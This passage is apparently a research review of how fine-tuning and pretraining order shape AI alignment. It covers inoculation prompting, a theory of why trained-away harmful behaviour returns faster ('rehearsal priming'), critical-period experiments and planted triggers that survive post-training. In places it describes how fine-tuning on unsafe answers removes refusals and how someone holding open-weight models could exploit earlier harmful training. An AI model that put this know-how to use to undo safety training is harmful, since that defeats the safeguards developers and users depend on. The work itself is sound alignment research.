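Some prompts can still trigger the behaviour, however. Tan and colleagues could bring broad misalignment back with the instruction "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, models trained without this instruction gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time, while most of those trained with it almost never did. When the instruction was restored, the models trained with it gave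 his name almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the behaviour.

In one test, training a model on its own answers reduced misaligned behavior but didn't eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using prompts that told it to answer falsely. When they later gave the same instruction with other questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had been trained on its own false answers, and about 22% of the time if another model had written them.

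Inoculation prompting, like the "good" and "bad" markers and the harmfulness tag in the pretraining experiments, indicates what kind of text a model is learning from. The same harmful examples can therefore have very different effects at the same point in training, depending on the text around them. An experiment on timing needs to keep that text constant while changing when the examples appear.

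## Why would a behaviour that was trained away return faster?

Retraining can change how often a language model gives harmful answers without changing which harmful answers it prefers. Huang, Chen and Dong argue in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that this leftover preference makes a behaviour return faster when the model trains on similar data again. Their theory predicts the same effect for safe behaviour. It applies to short fine-tuning with small steps, not to pretraining.

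### The alignment score

The theory sorts all possible answers to a prompt into two groups, aligned and non-aligned. The alignment score is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers and having another model judge them. "Aligned" means whichever behaviour they are tracking, which could be refusing harmful requests, writing positive film reviews or even giving bad advice.

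The simplest case has one prompt and answers of a single token. The network gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The theory then needs four quantities:

- P, the current probability of an aligned answer
- a, the probability of each token given that the answer is aligned
- b, the probability of each token given that the answer is non-aligned
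- p, the share of each token in the new training data

The model's overall distribution is P·a + (1 − P)·b. Suppose that a training step moves each token's logit only by that token's own error, meaning the gap between its share in the data and its current probability. With learning rate η, one step then changes P by about

ΔP = η × P(1 − P) × (rebound force + driving force),

where

rebound force = −P·Σa² + (1 − P)·Σb²

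driving force = (a − b)·p.

The sums run over all tokens, and the dot in the last line means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.

The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5 and close to zero when the model almost always or almost never gives an aligned answer. In longer answers, the same factor applies at each token, where P is now the chance, given the text so far, that the finished answer will be aligned. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", P is close to 1 and the remaining tokens hardly affect the score. This fits earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

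### Two forces

The driving force is positive if the new data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones, and negative if it resembles the non-aligned ones more.

The rebound force depends only on the model's current distribution. Σa² measures how concentrated the aligned answers are. It is 1 if they all use the same token and 0.25 if they are split evenly among four tokens. The rebound force is usually negative when P is high, which pushes P down, and positive when P is low, which pushes P up.

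The simplified formula for the rebound force has no term for an earlier state of the model, although the name suggests an elastic pull towards the pretrained model. If aligned and non-aligned answers are equally concentrated, the force is zero at P = 0.5, whatever the model did before fine-tuning. The rebound force also can't change a model without new training data. If that data matches the model's own answers exactly, the driving force cancels the rebound force and P stays the same on average.

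### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. Its harmful answers are divided evenly among four tokens, and the new training data contains the same four tokens in equal shares. No token is both a refusal and a harmful answer. The table compares a model whose refusals all use the same token with one whose refusals are divided evenly among four.

| | One refusal token | Four refusal tokens |
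|---|---|---|
| Σa² | 1 | 0.25 |
| Rebound force | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875 | −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.2 |
| Driving force | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sum of the forces | −1.125 | −0.45 |
| Change in P per unit of learning rate | 0.09 × −1.125 ≈ −0.101 | 0.09 × −0.45 ≈ −0.041 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the refusal rate from 90% to about 89.0% in the first model and 89.6% in the second.

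Uniform refusals are easier to reverse because training lowers the logits of the tokens that the model overuses most by the largest amount. In the model with uniform refusals, the single refusal token has a probability of 0.9 and never appears in the training data, so its logit falls by 0.9 times the learning rate. In the other model, each of the four refusal tokens has a probability of only 0.225, so its logit falls by a quarter as much. The logits of the harmful tokens rise equally in both models.

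In this example, the model with uniform refusals loses them 2.5 times as fast at any value of P, as long as a and b keep their shape. The speed also depends on P. Either model loses refusals fastest at a refusal rate of about 67%, and only about an eighth as fast at 99% as at 90%. Huang and colleagues' description of strongly aligned and strongly misaligned states as more reversible holds for the rebound force, but not for the speed, because P(1 − P) shrinks faster near the extremes than the force grows.

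### Varied refusals in real models

In a real network, training on one token also changes the logits of others. The full theory describes these effects with a matrix K, the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each entry gives how much training on one token in one context changes the logit of another token, possibly in another context. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, illustrates this with handwritten digits. Training a network on an image of a 4 changes its predictions for a 9 much more than its predictions for a 0.

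With these interactions, aᵀKa replaces Σa². Different refusals then protect a model only if the network treats them differently. If the network treats ten phrasings of "I can't help" as nearly interchangeable, training against one weakens the rest.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of variety on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They paired the same set of harmful requests with four kinds of safe answers, from least to most varied:

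1. one fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"
2. ten stock refusals, chosen at random
3. safe answers written by another model, Qwen3-8B
4. those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as playful, poetic and technical

Models with more varied answers reached higher safety rates. When the researchers then trained all the models on unsafe answers, those with less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when they started at the same safety rate. This agrees with the theory's prediction, and the paper recommends varied data for safety training.

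However, the fixed sentence is also much shorter than a written-out answer, so variety and length changed together. The safety test used the same requests as the training data, so it doesn't show how well variety protects a model on new requests. The higher safety rates after the first stage don't follow from the simplified formula. In that formula, concentrated refusals strengthen the driving force as well as the rebound force, so a model should learn them faster.

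A second version of the experiment used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, to undo the refusal training. Less varied refusals again disappeared faster. Huang and colleagues reason that unrelated data exerts almost no driving force, so the result shows the effect of the rebound force alone. But in their formula, both forces depend on the same entries of K, so data with little connection to harmful requests should make both small. Perhaps models trained on a fixed refusal had begun to refuse harmless requests too, and the Alpaca data trained directly against those refusals.

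### The priming effect

The alignment score measures only P, but training also changes a and b. A small change in the model's overall distribution has three parts:

ΔP·(a − b) + P·Δa + (1 − P)·Δb.

Only the first part changes the score. The other two move probability among aligned answers or among non-aligned answers, so a test that counts harmful answers can't detect them.

Suppose safety training raises P and moves a towards the particular safe answers in its data, and the model then trains on harmful answers until P returns to its original value. The harmful training only partly reverses the change in a. It lowers the probability of the most common safe answers fastest, which evens out a somewhat, but this effect weakens as safe answers become rare. When the model trains on the original safe data again, its remaining safe answers resemble that data more closely than they did the first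 time, so the driving force is stronger and P rises faster. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming.

A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose P is 0.1 in two models, and both divide their harmful answers evenly among four tokens. There are also four possible safe tokens, but the safe data contains only two of them, in equal shares. The first model has never seen this data and gives each safe token 25% of its safe answers. The second model is primed and gives 40% to each of the two tokens in the data and 10% to each of the other two.

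| | Never trained on the safe data | Primed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the safe tokens (a) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Driving force | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Rebound force | 0.2 | 0.191 |
| Change in P per unit of learning rate | 0.041 | 0.053 |

The two models refuse equally often, but the primed model learns about 31% faster at the first step.

### Three stages of training

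To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned base models in three stages. They first taught a model a behaviour for 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps, then trained it on the opposite behaviour, and finally returned to the first kind of data. Each stage drew on 8,192 examples. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, but left Qwen out of the safety tests because it had already received some safety training.

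The experiment had four versions. Stage one taught safe answers to harmful requests in one, incorrect or harmful advice in another, and positive or negative film reviews in the other two. The researchers searched step by step for the checkpoint whose alignment score had returned closest to its original value, and started stage three from there. They required a match within 0.5 percentage points for safety and film reviews, but allowed 3 points for harmful advice because that test had only 44 prompts, so 3 points was little more than one prompt.

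In all four versions, models with a longer first stage learned faster in stage three. The paper shows this only as curves averaged over three runs and doesn't give the speeds as numbers. Two checkpoints with matching scores could also differ slightly in behaviour, even beyond the tolerance, because with 1,000 sampled answers and a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points.

The paper does measure the trace left before stage three, by testing how well Gemma-2-2B predicted the stage-one text at the matched checkpoints. At equal P, a higher probability for the stage-one text means the model's answers within the group have shifted towards that text. The table gives the average loss per token over the three runs, where lower loss means better prediction.

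| Text from stage one | Base model | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 1.380 | 1.148 | 1.106 | 1.072 | 1.044 |
| Harmful advice | 2.326 | 2.164 | 2.188 | 2.100 | 2.143 |
| Positive reviews | 2.990 | 2.882 | 2.875 | 2.869 | 2.863 |
| Negative reviews | 3.037 | 2.919 | 2.914 | 2.909 | 2.902 |

The model with 1,024 steps gave each token in safe answers about 11% more probability than the model with 128 steps did, although both had returned to the same safety rate. The difference was only about 2% for film reviews, and there was no steady trend for harmful advice.

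The base model isn't a fair baseline for this comparison because it lacks the stage-two training as well as the stage-one training. Training on negative film reviews probably improves predictions of positive ones too, since both use the vocabulary of film criticism. A copy trained only on the opposite behaviour would show how much of the drop comes from stage one. Differences between the other columns are more informative, but a longer first stage may require a longer second stage to undo it.

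Priming is a form of savings, which *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) traces to classical research on memory. The paper notes that studies measure savings against different baselines, such as the learner's own first attempt or a model that never saw the material. Huang and colleagues mainly compare longer first stages with shorter ones, so their results show that more earlier training speeds up relearning, but don't measure the full advantage over a model with no earlier training. The third stage also seems to reuse examples from the first, so some of the speed may come from familiarity with those examples.

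### Small steps and a stable kernel

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small training steps. Huang and colleagues used learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. They derived the formula for plain gradient descent but trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients, so a force twice as strong doesn't necessarily produce twice the change. The formula also covers only supervised fine-tuning, not DPO or reinforcement learning.

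The theory also assumes that K stays relatively stable. This assumption comes from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025). Huang and colleagues extended that paper's framework from the probabilities of individual answers to the alignment score. In his thesis, Ren explains that the strengths of the interactions can change as long as their ranking stays about the same. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the first 30 or so of about 1,000 passes through the data were "a bit messy", but the ranking was fairly stable afterwards. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel also changes size during fine-tuning but hardly changes direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its initial state.

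Explaining priming requires a stronger version of this assumption, because the comparison is between models that have gone through different training. If the first stage changed K as well as a and b, a model could relearn faster because each update had become more effective, and the curves would look the same. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, and describe their experiments as evidence consistent with the theory.

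In pretraining, the network is still forming the representations that determine which texts affect each other. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predicted that the influence of one example on another can change sign as a network moves between stages of learning, and confirmed this in a toy model. Training on a document could therefore improve the model's prediction of another text early in pretraining but worsen it later. Pretraining also takes much larger steps, and many more of them. Huang and colleagues state that the stable-kernel assumption does not hold for pretraining.

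The theory can still describe the fine-tuning of a base model, with P, a and b starting at the values pretraining produced. If harmful text in pretraining shaped b, later harmful fine-tuning on similar text should have a stronger driving force. But neither the formula nor elasticity can predict whether the timing of that text matters.

The same limit applies to the paper's explanation of why models can recover "unlearned" knowledge after training on loosely related, harmless text. On this account, unlearning makes answers containing the knowledge rare but leaves b mostly intact, and related text can make those answers common again. Huang and colleagues restrict the explanation to knowledge acquired in fine-tuning and exclude methods such as RMU, which change a model's internal activations directly.

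### Is priming symmetric?

The formula is symmetric between good and bad behaviour, so swapping the labels "aligned" and "non-aligned" only reverses the sign of the change. In the worked example, a model with a single refusal token loses refusals at a rate of 0.101 when it refuses 90% of the time. If it refuses only 10% of the time and trains on that refusal, it regains refusals at the same rate. Uniform refusals are therefore easy both to remove and to restore.

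The film-review experiment is the closest comparison, because both directions used the same number of examples and learning rate. Increasing the first stage from 128 to 1,024 steps lowered the remaining loss by 0.019 for positive reviews and 0.017 for negative ones. These reductions were nearly equal, as the theory predicts, but positive and negative reviews are much more alike than refusals and harmful answers. The safety and harmful-advice tests differ in data, learning rate and scoring, so they don't show which behaviour returns faster.

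Other experiments offer partial evidence that harmful behaviour returns faster after being trained away. Yang and colleagues reported that harmful compliance returned faster at first in all three model sizes, though in the largest the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on good health advice, the feature linked to morally questionable characters became less active but did not return to its original level. This remaining activity could be the kind of trace that causes priming, but they did not test whether the model would become misaligned again more quickly.

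Rao and colleagues planned a direct comparison by running their fine-tuning cycle in both orders, bad-good-bad and good-bad-good. Gradients were smaller during the safe phases, which suggests that the model needed less change to learn safe advice. The model was instruction-tuned, so it had probably trained on safe answers before the experiment, and the safe phase may itself have been a re-exposure. But the safe answers were also longer, which could explain the difference because averaging over more tokens tends to make gradients smaller.

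Even if priming is symmetric, it doesn't benefit attackers and developers equally. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on harmful data and take advantage of any earlier harmful training. Earlier safety training would make the damage faster to repair, but that only helps if the person who controls the modified copy wants to repair it.

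## Do neural networks have critical periods, and do values fall within one?

Blurred images early in training can permanently damage an image network, much as a covered eye can damage a young animal's sight. Text models don't show this pattern when researchers vary when they introduce a second language. The experiments on harmful text don't fit a critical period well either, because models can still learn bad behaviour late in training, and no study has found early damage that later data can't repair.

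### A covered eye and a blurred image

If a kitten has one eye covered early in life, it can permanently lose vision in that eye. Covering the eye later does much less harm. In people with childhood cataracts, the amount of sight that surgery restores also depends on when the cataract began and how long it lasted. Biologists usually attribute this to biochemical changes that reduce the brain's plasticity, its ability to rewire itself.

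Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether a network without any such biochemistry would behave the same way. They trained networks to recognise objects in 32-by-32-pixel photographs. To imitate a cataract, they blurred images by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. Each network trained on blurred images for a set number of epochs (passes through the data), then on sharp images for another 160.

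If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered. Its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a block of 40 blurred epochs at different points in otherwise normal training. The block did the most damage at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or no harm late in training. Depriving kittens of sight in one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages produces a curve of similar shape.

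The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, to 16% of its starting value at epoch 60 and about 5% at epoch 100. That alone would make a late block of blur less damaging, and it would also make later training less able to repair earlier damage. But the falling rate can't be the full explanation, because the rate was highest at the start while sensitivity peaked later. The pattern also appeared at a constant rate, though over a longer time. That constant rate was only a fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiment, so a low rate could still be the cause even though a falling one isn't needed.

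The effect was stronger in deeper networks, and it also appeared in networks of other designs and with a different optimiser.

### Flipped images and white noise

Some early disturbances left no lasting damage. The researchers trained networks on upside-down images, or on images with the labels shuffled so that every picture of a cat might be labeled a truck. Once they corrected the images or labels, the networks quickly returned to normal accuracy. Human adults can likewise adapt to an inverted visual field.

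An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures, so the network can learn to detect them. Shuffling the labels changes only which name goes with which object. Blur removes fine detail, and the network never learns to use it.

Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. The researchers suggest that a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that images have no fine structure, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. Animals raised in complete darkness also tend to suffer milder effects than animals raised in the light but deprived of sight, and can have a longer critical period.

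### Information in the weights

To explain the window, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the output probabilities change by about δ · Fδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. A weight with low Fisher information can change with little effect on the output. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they tracked the sum of its diagonal,

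tr(F) = E ‖∇ log p(y | x)‖²,

which is the average squared size of the gradient when the label y is drawn from the network's own predictions for the image x.

This quantity rose steeply early in training and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur followed almost the same curve. In a normal network, the middle layers carried most of the information. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, the upper layers carried more of it, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped even when training continued on sharp images. If the blur ended sooner, information could still move back to the middle layers.

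On this account, early training determines what each layer does, and later training can make only smaller adjustments. The matching curves don't prove this, since Fisher information and sensitivity to blur could both be high simply because the network is learning fastest then.

### Competition between pathways

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto reproduced the effect in a linear network (*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, 2023). Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the results. Their network has two pathways, like two eyes, and adds their outputs.

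Suppose the task requires a feature of strength S, and the two pathways supply K<sub>a</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> of it. If all layers of a pathway start equally strong, the equations reduce to

rate of change of K<sub>a</sub> ∝ D × K<sub>a</sub><sup>2 − 2/D</sup> × (S − K<sub>a</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>),

where D is the number of layers, and the same holds for K<sub>b</sub>. The last factor is the remaining error, which both pathways share. The middle factor gives an advantage to the pathway that is already stronger, and the advantage grows with depth.

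For example, let S be 10 and let both pathways start at 0.01. The table shows what happens if pathway B can't learn until pathway A reaches 1.

| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

With one layer, both pathways then grow at the same speed, so B ends up only slightly behind. With four layers, A learns nearly the whole feature before B grows noticeably.

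Blocking B after the network has learned the feature changes nothing, because no error remains for either pathway to learn from. In this model, the critical period ends because the network has finished learning the task. The network can still change, and it would start learning again if new data created a new error.

Simulations with four-layer pathways and a constant learning rate showed the same pattern. When one pathway was blocked for the first 150 epochs, every feature ended up in the other. Blocking a pathway in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect.

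However, the network as a whole computed the same function in every case, so a test of its behaviour would have found no difference. Early deprivation changed which pathway computed that function.

### Later data can repair the damage

To study a case in which behaviour does change, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table. The networks trained first on a table that combined ten underlying patterns, then on one that combined only five. A long first phase permanently worsened a network's predictions of the second table's hidden entries when it was shown 2,000 of the 10,000 entries, but made no difference when it was shown 3,000 or 4,000.

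When few entries are visible, many different tables fit the data, and earlier training influences which one the network learns. More data rules out the wrong tables. Training first on a table simpler than the second one also did no harm, so the damage depended on how the two tasks were related as well as on timing.

This part of the theory may be the most useful for thinking about values. Safety training covers only a small share of the situations an assistant will meet, so pretraining could influence how the model behaves in the rest. But that influence would come from gaps in the safety data, so broader safety data should remove it, even late in training.

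Early deficits can do more lasting damage in ordinary networks than in linear ones. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, fed the two halves of each image into separate pathways and blurred one half early in training. When the blurring lasted long enough, 180 more epochs on normal images did not restore full accuracy, and many units still responded only to the half that had never been blurred.

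There are two reasons to expect weaker critical-period effects in large language models. First, a standard theory of infinitely wide networks predicts no critical period, although real networks, which have finite width, do have one. Second, networks in the experiments became much more resilient when they had to reconstruct one input from the other as well as classify images. Language models learn by predicting parts of their own input, which is more like reconstruction than classification.

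### A second language in text models

People who begin a second language after childhood usually become less proficient than those who begin early. Adults who move abroad rarely forget their first language entirely, but children can. Korean-born adoptees in France showed no recognition of Korean as adults, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel et al., 2024) looked for both effects in the language models GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million). Some models trained on alternating batches of two languages from the start. Others completed six passes through 600 million tokens of German or Finnish before starting English. Both groups trained on the same amount of English.

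Models that started English late learned it about as well as models that alternated between languages, or slightly better, whereas a critical period would have made them learn it worse. Models that learned English first forgot almost all of it after switching to another language. Training for 48 passes on each language instead of six gave the first language much longer to become entrenched, but did not protect it. Only continued exposure to the first language prevented the loss.

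The researchers could produce both human effects artificially. After training the model on the first language, they added a penalty for changing its parameters, which was larger for parameters with high Fisher information. The model then kept more of its first language and learned the second less well. This shows that lower plasticity is enough to produce the human pattern. But the researchers chose the strength of the penalty, so the experiment can't show how much plasticity a model loses in normal training.

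When they switched the models to the second language, they also restarted the learning rate and the optimiser, as developers usually do before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this may have made the models artificially plastic. The second language might have been harder to learn if the learning rate had kept falling.

### Speech models and a lost language

Children hear language long before they read it, so a speech model might be a better comparison. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained HuBERT, which learns from audio without transcripts, on recordings of parents talking to young children. They trained the models on Japanese or French for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then for 120,000 steps on English, either alone or mixed with the first language. They tested whether the models could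 tell apart similar sounds, such as "dig" and "dog".

Models that started training on English later generally performed the same or better on English sounds. When models were trained on English first and then without it, those trained on it longer lost more accuracy, though their accuracy may also have been higher to begin with. Both results are the opposite of what a critical period predicts.

However, all the models that began with another language ended up worse at English than a model trained only on English, especially if the first stage was short. This may reflect lasting damage from early data, or it may result from the training method. HuBERT learns to predict labels derived from an earlier model's features. Here those features came from the first language, so a short first stage may have produced poor labels for English.

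A forgotten language can still leave a trace. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated international adoption by training speech recognition models on one language and then switching abruptly to another. The models had 109 million parameters and trained on French, German or English.

In the main example, a model trained for 8,400 updates on German and then switched to French. Within about 4,000 updates of the switch, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%, almost the same as when the researchers scrambled the audio input. Its accuracy in French eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

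When trained on German again, the model that had switched from German to French reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so most of the speedup came from the earlier German training rather than from learning any language before French.

The traces were in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the audio. These layers respond to features of sound before the network has sorted them into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Swapping these layers between the two models removed much of the advantage in relearning. The traces were strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language, and on average they weakened slightly with further updates.

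The researchers removed the usual decline in the learning rate. The rate was still warming up when the language changed, so a falling rate can't have preserved the German.

Plantinga and colleagues describe their results as critical-period effects caused by learning instead of biological ageing. But they measured savings, meaning that a lost ability is easier to recover, and savings don't require a critical period. They never introduced the same amount of German in the middle of a long French run, so German might have left just as strong a trace if it had come later. Savings also differ from the critical-period effect in kittens, where covering an eye makes normal vision harder to develop.

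### Do order effects shrink in larger models?

Experiments on small models could exaggerate the importance of timing if early data mainly causes problems in small networks. Harwani and Zheng tested this possibility by comparing networks trained on a target task from the start with networks first trained on something else.

In simple image networks, the other task was memorising random labels. Narrow networks that started with this task stayed worse at the target task, even after forgetting most of the random labels. In wide networks, the gap almost disappeared. The units most active in the two tasks also overlapped less in wide networks, which suggests that a wide network can learn the target task with units that were barely active in the first task.

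Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, some models received English and others received code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model received a mix of three quarters English and one quarter the other material. At all three sizes, the models that had started with other material were worse at predicting English. The larger models had also received more data, and the researchers conclude that models remain sensitive to early data when their capacity is small for the task.

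But the amount of English may explain this result. The English-first models trained on English in 87.5% of their updates, compared with 37.5% for the others. The researchers judged each half of training long enough for the models to converge, but the largest model saw only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, so it could probably still have learned a lot from more English.

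In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) avoided this problem by using the same text in every run. They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three measures, such as how early in life people learn the words. At 1 billion parameters, they compared random order with only one of the sorted orders.

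The order of the data mattered most in the smallest models. Random order produced noisier gradients in models of up to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million, it also caused the layer that produces word predictions to deteriorate late in training. These differences were smaller in models with 410 million parameters. In a detailed analysis, the smallest model went through the same sequence of learning phases under every order tested, though it spent different amounts of time in each.

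Sorting the text by vocabulary also sorted it by source. For example, ordering by word frequency put more computer code early and more web pages late. The study therefore shows that order can matter, but not which property of the early text caused the effect.

These results suggest that order matters less in larger models if the amount of data stays constant, but they may not apply to values. Minder and colleagues found a larger benefit from early reflections in their larger model, which had also trained on more data. Hu and colleagues found that planted triggers survived post-training more often in larger models.

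### Three predictions about harmful text

It is easy to see why people apply the idea of a critical period to values. Tice and colleagues, for instance, suggest that tendencies learned early may be difficult to overwrite because pretraining accounts for most of a model's data. But that is an argument about the amount of data. A true critical period would require the following:

- The window closes, so the same data has less effect afterwards.
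- Later data can't repair the damage.
- Early exposure has more effect than an equal amount of late exposure.

There is little sign of a critical period after which language models become harder to change. Pythia models learned a planted trigger about equally fast at three points in pretraining. Two of those points fell between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, when most of Pythia's benchmark gains occur according to earlier research cited by Elgaar and Amiri, and the third came well after. Documents about misaligned AI changed base models most when they came last in training, and a few thousand examples of insecure code were enough to misalign an assistant that had already been trained.

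The evidence for irreparable damage is also weak. Models forgot passages planted only in the first quarter of pretraining, and models that saw documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining behaved better than the baseline after post-training. Some planted triggers survived post-training, but the documents containing them appeared throughout pretraining, not just early on. Yang and colleagues found that harmful compliance returned faster in models that had already gone through a harmful phase, but that phase came after pretraining, when an early window should already have closed.

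The third prediction has the most support, though the support is indirect. Models retained music better when some of it came in pretraining, and reflections on values improved behaviour more when they appeared throughout pretraining than only at the end. But in both experiments the early exposure continued until the end of pretraining, so neither isolates an early window. When Lu and colleagues swapped the order of two equal blocks of web and safety text near the end of training, the later block had the stronger effect.

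### Filtering as deprivation

Covering an eye deprives it of input, so the closer equivalent is filtering out harmful text, rather than the usual comparison to harmful text itself. If early exposure to harmful topics were necessary, a model that missed it should remain poor at recognising or handling them.

Longpre and colleagues found that models were worse at recognizing abuse when their training data had been strictly filtered for toxicity, which fits this idea. But they applied the filters throughout pretraining, so the experiment can't show that the missing text had to come early.

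Sam and colleagues came closer to testing early deprivation, because one of their models trained only on safe text for the first 60% of pretraining. It was still one of their safest base models under ordinary sampling, so the long delay apparently did no lasting harm. Linear probes separated harmful from safe text better in models with shorter delays, but those models had also seen more safety material.

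### Recency, savings and the learning rate

Simpler explanations cover most of these results. Recency explains why late documents had the largest effect on base models and why text from early in pretraining disappeared, but not why some of the music lasted longer when it came earlier.

Savings can explain why harmful compliance returns faster after safety training seems to have removed it. The explanation requires some trace of the earlier training, but that trace could form at any time. If there is a critical period, compliance should return fastest in the models exposed earliest, which savings alone don't imply.

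A falling learning rate can be mistaken for the end of a critical period, because both reduce the effect of new data. Raising the rate again helps distinguish them. New data should regain its effect if the low rate was the only cause, but much less so if the network had become rigid. The language experiments of Constantinescu and colleagues support the first explanation, since their models learned a second language well once the rate restarted. In the experiments of Tice and colleagues, the rate had also risen again before the late documents were introduced.

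Overtraining is another reason to doubt that models simply harden with age, since longer pretraining sometimes made them easier for fine-tuning to disrupt.

The moving block of blur is a good design for a direct test of whether timing matters. Researchers could save copies of a model at several points in pretraining, set them all to the same learning rate, and train each on the same block of harmful text. Each copy would then get the same amount of clean text and the same safety training before being exposed to harmful text again. Souly and colleagues did the first part of this experiment with planted triggers.

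### Are values more like edges or labels?

The analogy is most helpful for separating low-level from high-level learning. Blur interfered with basic visual features and caused lasting damage, while flipped images and shuffled labels did not. In the speech models, the traces of a lost language were also in the lowest layers. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low-level features are hard to revise because so much else depends on them, whereas a network can easily change a high-level category.

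By this reasoning, early training might have lasting effects on how a model represents words, styles and perhaps the concept of abuse. Refusing or complying with an abusive request seems closer to choosing a label, and later training should be able to change that choice. This would fit the finding that relatively few safety training examples can bring harmful compliance close to zero.

One objection is that a model's values may be less like a label than they appear. If the assistant is a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining, many different behaviours could depend on that character. Wang and colleagues found a feature for morally questionable characters, which partly supports this. But a little training on good examples almost eliminated the misaligned answers, so a feature can influence many behaviours without being hard to change.

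### What changes with age

Children change with age in ways that models do not. A child's brain removes unused connections, insulates its nerve fibres and concentrates language functions in one hemisphere. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss of plasticity comes from these changes and how much from learning itself. Social changes may contribute too, since older learners may spend less time around the new language or be less willing to experiment.

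A language model keeps the same connections throughout training, and only their strengths change. The developer controls the learning rate and can raise it at any time. An "older" model is one that has processed more text, and its age is a weak predictor of how easily further training can change it.

The image experiments also differ from language model pretraining in how they use data. The networks were trained on the same pictures in every epoch, so 40 epochs of blur meant 40 passes through an entirely blurred dataset. Language models are usually trained on most documents only once, and harmful pages are mixed with far more harmless ones. Even early in pretraining, such a model always gets some normal text, unlike a covered eye, which gets no normal images.

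A developer who took the analogy to critical periods literally could screen the first part of the training data carefully but neglect the last part, where texts about misaligned AI had the largest immediate effect. The developer could also wrongly assume that a model exposed to harmful text early on cannot be corrected.
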